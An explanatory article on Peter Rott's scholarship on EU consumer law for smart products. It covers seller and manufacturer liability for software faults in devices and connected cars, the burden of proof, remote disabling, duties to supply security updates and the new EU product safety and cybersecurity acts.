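# Peter Rott on consumer protection for smart products and software updates

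## Peter Rott and the law on goods that run on software

Peter Rott is a German legal scholar who writes on European consumer law. Some of his work examines which business is responsible to the consumer when a product that depends on software, such as a car or a smart household device, goes wrong. He has been professor of civil, commercial and information law at the University of Oldenburg since November 2022 and was previously a professor at the University of Kassel. According to the University of Oldenburg's notice *Peter Rott appointed*, his current focus is the digitalisation of the economy and society from the consumer's and user's point of view.

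Consumer organisations and EU institutions commissioned much of this work. The University of Oldenburg's *Research* page lists clients including the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, or vzbv), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) in Brussels, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Rott writes from the consumer's perspective. In a legal opinion for the vzbv, *Rechtspolitischer Handlungsbedarf im Haftungsrecht, insbesondere für digitale Anwendungen* ("The need for reform in liability law, especially for digital applications"), Rott (2018) set out how the law should change and expressly left aside proposals to reduce manufacturers' liability for the sake of innovation. The opinion argues in detail for stronger consumer rights but does not give a full account of the costs to manufacturers.

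### Why software unsettles the old law

For example, a consumer buys a smoke detector from an electronics shop. The detector connects to the home network and sends alarms to the owner's phone. One company built the device, another wrote its software, and a third runs the online service that sends the alarms. Some months later the detector downloads an update, and when a fire then breaks out, it does not go off.

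The older rules assume that a product is finished when it leaves the factory. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 (85/374/EEC), for example, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account, among other things, when the producer put it into circulation. The detector that failed had changed somewhat since the shop sold it. In the 2018 opinion Rott, citing the jurist Christiane Wendehorst, concluded that in contract law a one-off sale becomes a continuing obligation once goods change through updates. Software that learns during use adds to the difficulty, because by the time it causes damage it may differ from what the consumer acquired.

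Smart products also involve several firms. The buyer of the detector usually has a contract only with the shop, which neither wrote the software nor runs the alarm service. Rott (2021) pointed out in *The Digitalisation of Cars and the New Digital Consumer Contract Law* that before the EU reformed its sales law in 2019, most member states would have treated such a digital service as a matter for a separate service contract, under which the provider was usually liable only for fault.

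The owner also cannot tell whether the cause was a dead sensor, a mistake in the update, an outage of the online service or an intrusion by hackers, and a different firm would be responsible for each. This matters because the burden of proof determines which side loses when a fact cannot be established. Rott acknowledged in 2018 that consumers already struggled to prove defects in conventional products. In his view, digitalisation makes this harder because it is less clear who is responsible when third parties supply and maintain the software or the network.

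### Contract, product safety and liability for harm

Three bodies of law are relevant to the silent detector. They involve different parties, so a consumer who confuses these laws may make a claim against the wrong business.

Contract law requires the shop to deliver goods in conformity, meaning goods that match both the contract and what a consumer may reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the buyer can demand repair or replacement and, in certain cases, a lower price or an end to the contract. The Sale of Goods Directive, the EU law on sellers' liability for faulty consumer goods, extends this duty to "goods with digital elements", which are physical items that contain or connect to software or a digital service and cannot perform their functions without it. A shop that sells the detector with phone alarms as part of the deal is therefore liable for the alarm service, even though another company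 runs it. The shop can then claim its losses from the firm that caused the fault.

Different rules apply if the owner later signs up with a security company that monitors the alarm for a monthly fee. That contract is separate from the sale and falls under the Digital Content Directive, which covers digital content and services that consumers acquire separately. The owner must then claim against the security company. Because the two directives are mutually exclusive, whom the consumer must claim against for the same malfunction can depend on how they acquired the software. Rott examined this problem for connected cars. Both directives leave compensation for harm largely to national law.

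Under product safety law, manufacturers owe the public a duty to sell only safe products, and authorities enforce it whether or not anyone has been harmed. Rott described the German system in his country report for Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues (2020), *Study for the preparation of an Implementation Report of the General Product Safety Directive*. Under the German Product Safety Act as it stood in 2020, the authorities could act once the facts gave them reason to suspect a risk to health or safety. They could prohibit sales, order a public warning, or require a business to withdraw or recall a product. Rott added that they might also order a software update where technically feasible and not excessively expensive. Most businesses complied without a formal decision. Penalties were rare. Seven of the sixteen German states listed none in their latest annual reports.

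The same report illustrates how software affects the division of labour among authorities. Products with embedded software usually communicate by radio, so the Federal Network Agency was responsible for monitoring smart washing machines, and it mainly looked at risks such as radiation. If its staff noticed sharp edges on a machine, they had to pass the case to another authority or a laboratory. The Federal Office for Information Security dealt with the integrity of data but not with health and safety. Rott wrote that apparently no authority had yet taken up the physical aspects of cybersecurity. One example is a smoke detector that hackers have switched off.

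The uncertainty extended beyond Germany. Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues (2021) examined the EU's 2001 product safety law in *Study to support the preparation of an evaluation of the General Product Safety Directive*, for which Rott wrote the legal part. They found that only a few member states expressly applied their national safety laws to software that a business later embeds in a product, while others did not apply them to such software at all. They also gave the example of a hacker disabling a smart smoke detector, which injures nobody directly. It was unclear how far the 2001 definition of safety covered such indirect risks. The EU has since replaced the Directive with the General Product Safety Regulation. The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346* (2023) list new technologies and online selling among the reasons for the revision.

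Liability for harm falls on the producer, which under the 1985 Directive must pay compensation when a defect in its product causes damage. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The injured person need not have bought the product, so a guest injured by the smoke can claim just as the owner can. The justification, as Rott summarised it in 2018, is that the producer can control a product's risks better than its user can, and can insure against them and spread the cost across all buyers through the price.

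The maker of a defective component is liable together with the maker of the finished product. Rott counted the supplier of faulty software as a component maker, although lawyers disagreed on whether software by itself was a "product" under the 1985 Directive. A shop can avoid this liability by naming the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. The injured person can obtain money for harm already done, but the Directive contains no right to a repair or an update.

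In court, the boundaries between these areas of law are less strict than the legislation suggests. German judges treat a breach of product safety rules as an unfair commercial practice, so competitors and consumer organisations can seek an injunction without waiting for an authority to act. In his 2020 report, Rott found that such cases were more common than court challenges to the authorities' measures. An injured person can also, with some effort, use a breach of safety rules to support a claim for damages under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code.

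### The EU acts and their dates

Five EU acts now cover this ground.

| Act | What it governs | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of Goods Directive, (EU) 2019/771 | A seller's liability to consumers for faulty goods, including goods with digital elements | 1 January 2022 |
| Digital Content Directive, (EU) 2019/770 | Digital content and digital services that a consumer acquires separately from goods | 1 January 2022 |
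| General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988 | General safety rules for consumer products | 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, (EU) 2024/2847 | Manufacturers' cybersecurity duties for products with digital elements | 11 September 2026 for reporting duties; 11 December 2027 for most others |
| 2024 Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853 | Producers' liability, without proof of fault, for harm from defective products | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

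A regulation applies directly, but a directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties. Germany implemented the two 2019 directives by amending its Civil Code with effect from 1 January 2022, as Kahl and Lie (2022) explain in *Impact of the new digital purchase law on connected vehicle services*. Enforcing the General Product Safety Regulation is still mainly up to authorities, but according to Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament's legislative work, the regulation also allows representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many consumers.

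The "products with digital elements" in the Cyber Resilience Act are a wider class than the "goods with digital elements" in sales law, because they include software that a business sells separately. The 1985 Product Liability Directive still applies in early December 2026 and will continue to apply to products that reached the market on or before 9 December 2026, so a smoke detector that is already installed stays under the old rules.

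### Rott's texts on the subject

Seven texts matter here. The University of Oldenburg's *Publications* page lists all of them except the 2018 opinion.

- **May 2018:** In the vzbv opinion, which he wrote at Kassel, Rott examined product liability, tort, product safety and contract law and made ten proposals, including an express duty to supply security updates and easier proof for injured consumers.
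- **2020:** He wrote a chapter on product liability in the age of digitalisation for a volume in honour of the legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel.
- **July 2020:** His German country report for the European Commission covered the national product safety rules and the work of the authorities that enforce them.
- **March 2021:** He supplied the legal part of the Commission's evaluation study on the General Product Safety Directive and was one of six named authors of its second volume, the impact assessment by Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues (2021).
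- **2021:** In the article on cars he applied the two 2019 directives to vehicles whose functions depend on software from several suppliers.
- **December 2021:** With Natali Helberger and Hans-W. Micklitz he wrote a report for BEUC, *The Regulatory Gap* (2021), on whether four proposed EU digital laws, among them the Artificial Intelligence Act, left room for stronger consumer law.
- **2023:** He contributed a chapter on Germany's implementation of the two 2019 directives to the yearbook of the DGRI, a German society for law and information technology.

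Of these seven texts, the 2018 opinion and the article on cars contain most of Rott's reasoning about software in consumer products. *The Regulatory Gap* is mainly about online platforms, advertising and technical standards, and covers smart products only in passing. Teams wrote the Commission studies, so their general findings are not Rott's alone, although the German country report carries only his name. All seven texts came out before the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act and the 2024 Product Liability Directive in October 2024, so his criticisms of liability law concern the 1985 Directive.

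Rott's university pages list no newer text on software updates. The closest later work is a March 2024 report on digital fairness for BEUC. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Latest news* page, his work on that report concentrated on the burden and standard of proof. In 2025 and 2026 he turned mainly to debt collection, consumer credit, collective redress and the rental of movable property. He is also one of four editors of the *Handbook of Consumer Law*, whose fourth edition appeared in December 2025.

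## A connected car with a faulty function: who must put it right

A consumer buys a new car from an independent dealer, who advertised it with a navigation system. The manufacturer built in the screen and the software, another company supplies the maps, and an online service sends live traffic data. A few months later the system stops finding routes, although the car still drives normally.

Rott chose cars for his 2021 article because much sales litigation concerns them and many firms contribute to their software. He cited a United Nations estimate that a car contains up to 150 electronic control units and about 100 million lines of code. If the engine control software fails, the Sale of Goods Directive clearly applies. It is less clear whether the directive applies to navigation software, since a car can run without it.

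### Does the sale of the car include the navigation?

The Sale of Goods Directive covers a car's software and digital services on two conditions. Under Article 2(5)(b), their absence must "prevent the goods from performing their functions". Under Article 3(3), the buyer must receive them with the car under the sales contract.

Rott concluded that the functions in the first condition need not be main ones. He therefore rejected a narrow reading that would exclude navigation because a car without it still gets people from one place to another. He relied on the drafting history. The Commission's proposals of 2015 and 2017 referred to digital content whose functions are subordinate to the "main functionalities" of the goods. Academic critics, including the European Law Institute, found this unclear, and the final definition leaves it out. The definition also uses the plural, "functions". Whether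 something is a function of the goods depends on what the parties agreed, what is normal for goods of that type and what a consumer can reasonably expect, including from advertising. If a dealer advertises a car with navigation, the navigation is one of its functions.

Karin Sein, a contract lawyer whom Rott often cites, had also concluded in 2020 that the functions need not be main functions. Rott found further support in recital 14 of the Directive, which mentions traffic data for a navigation system, but this is weaker support than it looks because the example fits a portable navigation device just as well. His reading also makes the scope of the law depend on buyers' expectations, and he conceded that the "normal" functions of new smart products keep changing. Even so, the narrow reading has a worse result, because a dealer could use the navigation system to sell the car and then send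 the buyer to the map company when the system failed.

The second condition is that the sales contract covers the software. The parties need not mention it expressly, since a buyer's reasonable expectations can make it part of the contract. In case of doubt, the software is presumed to be covered under Article 3(3). As with the smoke detector's alarm service, it makes no difference who supplies the software or whether the buyer has to accept a third party's licence terms. The dealer also cannot avoid liability by having the buyer download the promised function after the sale. The dealer is therefore responsible for the maps and the incoming traffic data as well as the screen.

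Rott called this inclusion of third-party software perhaps the most important feature of the Directive. Dirk Staudenmayer, a scholar he cites, also stressed the advantage of having only one business to claim against. The Commission and the Council made a political choice to put embedded software under sales law, against the position of the European Parliament.

It also made the link between device and software matter more. Vereecken and Werbrouck pointed out in *Goods with Embedded Software* that the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 treats a device with embedded software as goods, however closely the two are linked. They expected the closeness of that link to become important in deciding which of the newer rules apply.

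### When a separate software contract is genuine

A dealer who wants to avoid this liability might sell the car as "ready for navigation" and leave the buyer to make a second contract with the service provider. The Directive permits this in principle. Recital 16 gives the example of a consumer who buys a smartphone without an operating system and gets one from a third party. The seller may even arrange the second contract. The Digital Content Directive then applies to the software, as it does to the separately monitored smoke alarm.

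Rott saw a conflict with Article 21, which prevents sellers from contracting out of the Directive to the consumer's disadvantage. He argued that the separation must be "genuine" and gave two signs that it is artificial. The first is that the buyer only has to register on the manufacturer's website to receive the service free of charge, since the price of the car then evidently includes it. He took the same view of a service that is free at first and costs money later. The second is that the sales contract already fixes the provider, so the buyer cannot choose one.

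Rott supported this with an analogy from consumer credit. If a dealer arranges the loan for a car, EU law treats the loan and the purchase as a "commercial unit", so the two businesses cannot use separate contracts to weaken the buyer's position. He relied on the 2008 Consumer Credit Directive, which a new directive replaced on 20 November 2026. He also pointed to the Consumer Rights Directive, under which certain ancillary contracts end when the main contract does.

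The analogy supports Rott's aim better than his exact result. The credit rules define a linked agreement and set out its consequences, while the Sale of Goods Directive contains no test of genuineness. A linked loan also remains a separate contract with the bank, whereas on Rott's reading the navigation service becomes part of the sale. Free registration is the more convincing of his two signs, because it is evidence of what the buyer paid for. Lack of choice is more doubtful, because a seller who acts as intermediary, as recital 16 allows, may well offer only one provider.

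It is simpler to determine who is responsible when the buyer chooses to add software later. Rott's example is a newly developed parking assistant that the owner installs through an app. The dealer never promised it and isn't responsible for it. The owner has a claim under the Digital Content Directive against the app's provider, who may be outside the EU. Buyers had even less protection before 2019, because the old Consumer Sales Directive did not cover downloads. Vereecken and Werbrouck observed that the right to withdraw within fourteen days might be the only special protection left.

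Most of the rules in the two directives are the same. However, only the Sale of Goods Directive lets member states require buyers to report a fault within a set period, and only the Digital Content Directive gives the trader a right to modify the software. German law also distinguishes digital products from goods with digital elements. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that examined connected-vehicle services, sections 327 and following of the Civil Code apply to the former and general sales law to the latter.

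The EU legislature expected to revisit this division. The review clause in the EU's Sale of Goods Directive (*Article 25 Review*) required the Commission to report by 12 June 2024 on remedies, the burden of proof and whether the two directives form a coherent framework. The Commission's consumer law package of 11 November 2026, which is still a proposal, addresses other laws. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and amend the Consumer Rights and ePrivacy Directives, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

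The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related distinction in *Sky Österreich* (C-234/25), decided in July 2026, where it had to determine whether streaming subscriptions are digital content or digital services for the purposes of the right of withdrawal. E+H's *CJEU on the Right of Withdrawal for Streaming Subscriptions* explains that a streaming offer is generally a digital service if the provider continuously updates it and tailors it to the user. Live navigation has some of the same features. But the Sale of Goods Directive covers both digital content and digital services, so this classification does not determine whether the car dealer is liable.

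### What the buyer has to prove

The buyer only has to show that the car, or one of its features, does not work, without having to identify the cause. Rott drew on *Faber*, a 2015 Court of Justice judgment about a car that had caught fire. The Court held that the buyer did not have to show why. Cars are not supposed to catch fire, so the fire itself established the lack of conformity.

A seller is normally liable only for faults that already existed at delivery. Under Article 11, a fault that appears within one year is presumed to have existed at delivery unless the seller proves otherwise. Under the previous directive, this period was six months. If the contract provides for software or a digital service to be supplied continuously, as with live traffic data, the seller is also liable for faults in it that arise after delivery. That liability lasts at least two years, and the seller bears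 the burden of proof throughout.

| Fault appears | Hardware | Continuously supplied software or service |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year | Seller must prove that the fault was absent at delivery | Seller must prove that the software or service was in conformity |
| In the second year | Buyer must prove that the fault was present at delivery | Seller must prove that the software or service was in conformity |

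This causes little trouble for a navigation system, since a buyer can usually tell a broken screen from missing data. Rott's difficult example is a car that crashes and burns out because its brakes fail. After eighteen months, the burden of proof would be on the seller if the brake software failed and on the buyer if a mechanical part did, but the wreck may not show which it was.

Under the ordinary rules of civil procedure, a buyer who relies on the more favourable rule must show that it applies, in this case by proving that the software was the problem. Rott proposed that the seller should first have to prove that the software was in conformity. If the seller succeeded, the buyer would then have to prove that the hardware was already faulty at delivery.

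This goes further than existing law. Rott wrote that it "seems to be justified to extend the logic" of *Faber*. In that case, the Court decided that a buyer need not identify the cause of a fault to benefit from a presumption. It did not have to choose between two presumptions of different lengths, because the 1999 directive had only one. The argument for the extension is that a buyer who must show whether the fault lies in the software or the hardware has to identify its cause after all, which *Faber* made unnecessary.

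A seller could object that the legislature deliberately limited the presumption for hardware to one year. Under Rott's proposal, a seller who cannot show that the software was not at fault will sometimes pay for a mechanical fault in the second year. That is a real drawback, although sellers who can produce the evidence still benefit from the one-year limit. Member states may extend the presumption to two years, and the problem is smaller where they have done so, because the seller already bears the burden of proof for both kinds of fault during that time.

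Software does not wear out, and Rott thought that sellers could therefore meet this burden. But updates change software, so the version that passed its tests at the factory may not be the one that was running at the time of the crash. Software also depends on incoming data and reacts to sensors that do wear out. The fire may have destroyed the records. An independent dealer has no access to the source code and depends on the manufacturer for an analysis. A better reason for the proposal is that the dealer can at least ask the manufacturer, whereas the buyer usually has no contract with it. The manufacturer can also test the same version in other cars.

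The longer period applies only if the sales contract provides for continuous supply, and brake software that the manufacturer installs once may not qualify. André Janssen's chapter in *Smart Products*, edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2022), discusses updates separately for single and continuous supply. If a court regards the brake software as a single supply, then after the first year the buyer loses the advantage on which Rott's proposal depends.

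It also cannot help a buyer with two contracts. If either the built-in software or a separately acquired app could have caused the failure, the buyer has to choose whom to sue. Rott expected the buyer to need an expensive expert to make that choice.

### Repair, replacement, price reduction, termination

Once the lack of conformity is established, the buyer of the car with the failed navigation can first demand repair or replacement. Repair will usually mean a software update, which the dealer probably cannot write. Rott argued that the dealer cannot plead impossibility for that reason alone and must try to get the update from the manufacturer or another supplier. What happens if none of them supplies it is a question about the duty to update.

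Replacing the car with a new one of the same model does not fix the fault if every car of that model runs the same faulty software. A navigation system that is not deeply integrated with other functions can be exchanged for another on the market, but an integrated parking assistant perhaps cannot.

If the dealer refuses or fails to fix the fault, the buyer may either claim a lower price or terminate the contract, which means returning the car and recovering the price. The buyer cannot terminate the contract over a minor defect. The Directive does not define "minor", but Article 13(5) requires the seller to prove that a defect is minor. Rott used two older German rulings to illustrate the difference between minor and more serious defects.

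In December 2006 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne (OLG Köln) considered a defective navigation system that had cost 2,390 euros. The court added the cost of repair and held that the defect was not minor because the total exceeded 5% of the car's price. A month later the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf (OLG Düsseldorf) held that a steering-wheel control that no longer operated the infotainment system was a minor defect. The driver could still use a button elsewhere, so the court saw only a slight effect on safety. Rott noted that the control was meant to let drivers keep their eyes on the road.

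The Cologne calculation is easy to apply, but it favours buyers of cheaper cars. On a 60,000-euro car, the 5% threshold is 3,000 euros, so repairing the same navigation system would have to cost more than that to exceed it. The Düsseldorf approach is based on what the driver can still do, so it better reflects the use of the car, but its results are harder to predict. Defects in the brakes or in the software of a brake assistant are not minor on any view.

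The diesel scandal produced many more decisions. Volkswagen and other manufacturers had installed software that interfered with emissions controls when the cars were on the road, and they later offered an update. Some courts of first instance thought the update made the defect minor. Over time, courts tended to reject that view, because of doubts about the update's effect on fuel consumption and other emissions and because the cars had lost market value. A quick and cheap update does not necessarily put the buyer in the position the contract promised.

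If the buyer acquired the navigation under a separate contract, the sequence of remedies is much the same, but the remedies apply only to the software. The provider can update or replace the software but cannot be required to replace parts of the car. If the buyer terminates, only the navigation contract ends, and the buyer keeps the car. Whether a buyer can return the car can therefore depend on which of the two directives applies.

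The EU's 2024 directive on the repair of goods, which member states have had to apply since 31 July 2026, encourages buyers to choose repair by extending the seller's liability by one year when goods are repaired under that liability. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)155* (2024), the directive's own repair rules apply to defects for which the seller is not liable under the Sale of Goods Directive.

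### Switching a car off remotely

A function can also fail because someone has deliberately disabled it. Rott discussed the "digital brick", a device that a business switches off remotely, for example to enforce a disputed payment. He argued that a car would not be in conformity if it contained a mechanism for switching it off remotely without the buyer's consent or knowledge. He could imagine a manufacturer disabling a car because its owner had stopped paying for connected services.

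His example was RCI Banque, Renault's finance company, which leased batteries to consumers who had bought their electric cars separately. Its standard terms allowed it to block recharging after terminating the lease. The consumer advice centre of Saxony challenged the clause and won before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf in December 2019, the latest ruling when Rott wrote. The appeal court ruled in October 2021. Kainer and Halkenhäuser, who turned the dispute into an exam case for law students, report that the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld that judgment.

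The Federal Court of Justice decided on 26 October 2022 that the clause was invalid in consumer contracts because it put lessees at an unreasonable disadvantage. *German Federal Court of Justice*, by the commercial law firm Noerr, explains the reasoning. A lessee who withheld payment because of a defect would always risk termination and a blocked battery. The battery was specific to the manufacturer, so the lessee could not reasonably fit another make, and blocking it generally made the car, which was worth much more than the battery, unusable. The law also leaves the lessor with the risk that a lessee keeps using the property after the lease ends, but the lessor can claim compensation or ask for a deposit at the start. Noerr called the lessor's wish to protect itself understandable.

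The outcome fits Rott's concern, but the court relied on the law on unfair standard terms and did not decide whether the car was in conformity. Its reasoning is strongest where a small debt can immobilise an expensive vehicle, and weaker where a driver who stops paying for live traffic data loses only that data.

### Fewer suppliers, less competition

Rott ended his article by predicting that dealers will want as few third-party suppliers as possible, ideally only the manufacturer. A dealer who is liable for every supplier's software has to work out which firm caused a fault before seeking redress from it, and each additional supplier makes this harder. Rott did not expect many dealers to avoid this liability by selling cars with connectivity alone, because buyers prefer to have at least the essential software from one source. The result may be weaker competition among providers of digital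 services for cars, and higher charges.

He offered no market data for this. He reported that in 2021, before the new rules applied, buyers of new cars already had little choice beyond the manufacturer's service packages, and other providers mainly equipped older cars. Liability law may reinforce that pattern but did not create it. Changes in how cars are sold could have a larger effect. Rott assumed that most buyers have no contract with the manufacturer and treated Tesla as an exception. In March 2025, however, the OLG Stuttgart (2025) ruled on standard terms under which consumers order new cars directly from Mercedes-Benz AG. A manufacturer that sells directly is liable as the seller and controls most of the software, so it has less need for redress and little reason to bring in other suppliers.

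Rott's test for separate contracts creates the opposite incentive. If a software contract is genuine only when the buyer can choose the provider, a seller who wants to avoid liability for navigation has to offer a real choice. Whether sellers do will depend on how much they earn from their own service packages and how often the software fails.

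## A security hole found after the sale: who must supply the update, and for how long

A driver notices when a navigation system stops finding routes, but a device with a security hole keeps working, and its owner may hear of the danger only after someone has exploited it. The hole may have been in the software from the start, or the software may have been secure at delivery and become insecure as methods of attack improved. The owner needs an update in either case, but until recently the law treated the two cases differently.

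### Rott's proposal of 2018

Under German sales law as it stood in 2018, a buyer could require the seller to fix a security hole that existed at delivery, even if it was discovered later. Rott found that the courts recognised no right to free updates for holes that arose after delivery unless the contract promised them. At most, the principle of good faith required the seller to keep offering paid updates.

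Tort law obliged manufacturers to monitor their products after the sale, look actively for dangers and warn users. But strictly speaking, it didn't entitle anyone to an update, because an owner can avoid the danger by no longer using the device. Product safety law didn't solve this problem either, because outside food and animal feed, the duty to recall a product normally arose only when an authority ordered it.

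Rott therefore proposed an express duty for both the buyer's contract partner, usually the shop, and the producer. The contract partner would have to keep the product secure and working for its whole usual life. The producer would have to act as soon as it knew of a security defect, without waiting for an order, normally by supplying an update and otherwise by recalling the product. Giving both a duty makes sense because the buyer has a contract with the shop, but usually only the producer can get the software repaired.

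### The duty to update in contract law

The two 2019 directives adopted the contractual half of this proposal, but with a different time limit. Article 7(3) of the Sale of Goods Directive requires the seller to ensure that the consumer knows about and receives the updates, including security updates, that keep the goods in conformity. Article 8(2) of the Digital Content Directive places the same duty on a trader who supplies software separately.

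The duty to supply updates does not extend to improvements. In *Goods with Digital Elements And The Seller's Updating Obligation*, the contract lawyer Kalamees gives the example of a fitness tracker, whose seller must ensure that a security hole in its app is fixed but owes a new method of sleep analysis only if the contract promised one. In his 2021 article, Rott concluded that consumers may expect only a reasonable level of security, and that an industry standard could serve as the minimum. He thought it unclear exactly when an update is due and when it is too late.

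How long the duty lasts depends on whether the contract provides for the software to be supplied once or continuously. If the seller supplies it once, together with the device, the duty lasts as long as the consumer may reasonably expect, given the type and purpose of the goods and the circumstances of the contract. If the contract provides for continuous supply, as with live traffic data, the seller's duty lasts two years from delivery, or for the agreed period of supply if that is longer. The Digital Content Directive uses the same test of reasonable expectations for a single supply, but for continuous supply the duty lasts as long as the contract does.

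How long buyers can reasonably expect updates varies widely by product. Kalamees thinks that the buyer of a 15-euro digital photo frame that reads memory cards should probably expect none. For heating devices the period could be ten years, and for cars perhaps twelve. Kalamees finds it hard to say how long the seller of a 200-euro fitness tracker must provide updates, but prefers the flexible test to a fixed period. A fixed period would be too long for the photo frame and too short for the car.

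For durable goods, this test can lead to the same result as Rott's standard of the usual life, though a low price can reduce what a buyer may expect even if the device lasts for years. The rule for continuous supply departs further from his standard. Oddly, a buyer may be entitled to ten years of updates for a heater whose software came with it, but perhaps only two if the same heater depends on a continuous online service and the contract sets no period.

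Some authors also doubted that buyers could enforce the longer periods, because the seller's general liability for faults ends two years after delivery and they thought this limited the update duty as well. Kalamees replied that this would make Article 7(3) meaningless for long-lived goods, since a buyer entitled to five years of updates would have no remedy if the updates stopped after two and a half. German law removes much of the doubt. Under section 475e of the Civil Code, claims for a missing update do not lapse until twelve months after the update period ends.

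Consumers do not have to install updates, but under Article 7(4) a seller is not liable for a fault that results solely from a missing update if the consumer failed to install it within a reasonable time. This applies only if the seller told the consumer about the update and the consequences of not installing it, and the failure to install it was not due to poor instructions. Kalamees would apply this rule even when the consumer would have to delete other apps to make room for the update.

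This is hard on a consumer who has a good reason to refuse an update. While the EU was negotiating the rules, Schmidt-Kessel pointed out in *Richtlinie Digitale Inhalte* ("Digital Content Directive") that businesses often combine security updates with new functions or other changes. He wanted consumers to be able to object that an update was unreasonable, but Article 7(4) contains no such exception.

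### If the manufacturer does not deliver

On Rott's interpretation, a shop must try to get the update from the manufacturer or another supplier, as the car dealer must. It could also ask the manufacturer to promise updates to the consumer in a separate contract, but the shop would keep its own duty. If nobody supplies the update, developing one would usually cost the shop a disproportionate amount, so Article 13(3) allows it to refuse. The buyer's remaining options are a price reduction or ending the contract.

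Neither a price reduction nor ending the contract closes the security hole. Schmidt-Kessel had warned that a price reduction is a poor remedy for a missing security update, because few consumers want to keep using a dangerous device at a discount. Ending the contract removes the danger, but the consumer loses the device, and without compensation the refund may not pay for a replacement. He still thought the choice between the two could be left to the consumer.

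The more basic objection is that the law puts the duty on the seller, who is poorly placed to perform it. Kryla-Cudna, in *The update obligation for smart products*, follows Christiane Wendehorst in describing the seller's task as informing and organising. Even this is often impractical, because the seller would have to learn of each update and keep customers' contact details for years, whereas the manufacturer can put a message on the device's screen. Small retailers also have little power to make a manufacturer act.

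Kalamees is less worried about this. Small electronics shops have long sold vacuum cleaners that they cannot repair and have arrangements with those who can. But a traditional vacuum cleaner may never need repair, while a connected device constantly needs security updates. Before the new rules applied, Kalamees looked at the standard terms of Amazon, the electronics chain MediaMarkt and several German and Estonian car dealers, and found that none covered updates.

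EU law gives the seller a right of redress under Article 18. National law determines which business in the supply chain the seller can claim against and on what conditions. Kalamees warned that suppliers might exclude redress by contract, although German law largely prevents this.

Cross-border purchases create a further gap. The 1980 UN convention on international sales, which all EU states except Ireland and Malta have ratified, governs many contracts between retailers and foreign suppliers. Under Article 39(2), a retailer loses its rights if it does not report a fault within two years of receiving the goods. This limit was critical in a 2021 French case about defective Italian tiles. Kryla-Cudna argues that the convention can accommodate a duty to update, but that only new legislation can overcome the two-year limit. The objection is strong for durable goods, because the retailer's duty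 to the consumer can outlast its claim against the supplier by many years.

A direct claim against the manufacturer would avoid the problem. Wendehorst had proposed something similar, and Rott wrote in 2018 that the 1985 Product Liability Directive did not prevent such a claim for repair. The Sale of Goods Directive did not include one, so a duty on the manufacturer had to come from public law.

### Safety law: from the 2001 directive to the new regulation

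*Evaluation of the General Product Safety Directive* (Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues, 2021), a Commission study that Rott co-wrote, identified another problem with the 2001 directive besides its uncertain application to updates and stand-alone software. A product might be safe when it reached the market and become dangerous after an update, or after its machine-learning components continued to learn during use. The directive did not make clear how to assess such changes.

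In the companion volume, *Impact assessment on the potential revision of the General Product Safety Directive* (2021), Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues also found that recalls worked poorly. They estimated that consumers lost 19.3 billion euros in 2019 on unsafe products not covered by specific EU safety rules, counting the full purchase price of each product as a loss. Recalls reduced this loss by only about 0.4 billion euros. The estimates are highly uncertain, but the difference is so large that the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. The team expected a full revision of the directive, in the form of a regulation, to close the legal gap for stand-alone software.

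Cybersecurity was more controversial. According to Product Safety Letter's *DG Justice Has Eight Safety Ideas for AI & Connected Products* (2021), a report from the Commission's justice department recommended mentioning it in the definition of a safe product. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2022) asked legislators to delete the criteria on cybersecurity and learning functions from the draft regulation, arguing that other laws would deal with them better, but the legislators kept both.

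The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) explain that the General Product Safety Regulation applies to "any item", tangible or not, including apps and chatbots. Manufacturers must analyse a product's risks before selling it, including the risk that software or an update makes the device overheat. Depending on the product, the analysis must also cover protection against outside interference and any functions that learn or evolve. A business that substantially changes someone else's product, including by digital means, takes on the manufacturer's duties.

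Under the Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem and inform consumers and the authorities. This is close to the automatic duty Rott had proposed, but it does not give updates the priority he wanted. The Commission's examples of corrective measures include recalls, warnings and an end to sales but omit updates, even though an update can be the most effective way to make the product safe.

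If there is a recall, Article 37 requires the responsible business to offer a free and timely remedy. The consumer can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund. These rights do not apply if the manufacturer only sends an update over the internet, because a recall aims to get the product back.

A security hole that exposes only data is generally not a safety risk under the Regulation, which considers cybersecurity only where an attack could affect consumers' health and safety. Rott's 2018 bibliography lists a news report about a hole that let attackers spy through LG's robot vacuum cleaners. Such spying is a serious intrusion, but it does not make the machine physically dangerous. The boundary is not rigid, since the Commission includes mental health, and a stranger who can track a child's smartwatch may threaten the child's physical safety.

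Contract law protects data more clearly than safety law does. Recital 48 of the Digital Content Directive gives the example of a shopping app that exposes credit card details to spyware. Rott argued in 2021 that consumers may expect the same data security from software built into goods. The seller of a smart vacuum cleaner may therefore owe an update even where safety law requires nothing of the manufacturer.

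### The manufacturer's duty under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act fills much of this gap, because it protects data as well as people and places the duty on the manufacturer. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to deal with security holes throughout a "support period". They must supply security updates free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from updates that add functions. This separation also helps with Schmidt-Kessel's problem of unwanted extras.

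The Commission originally proposed a support period equal to the product's expected lifetime or five years, whichever was shorter. In *Protecting consumers from data theft and cyberattacks* (2023), Ramona Pop, executive director of the consumer federation vzbv, called five years insufficient because refrigerators and washing machines last much longer. The federation wanted updates for the whole expected lifetime, independent checks and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

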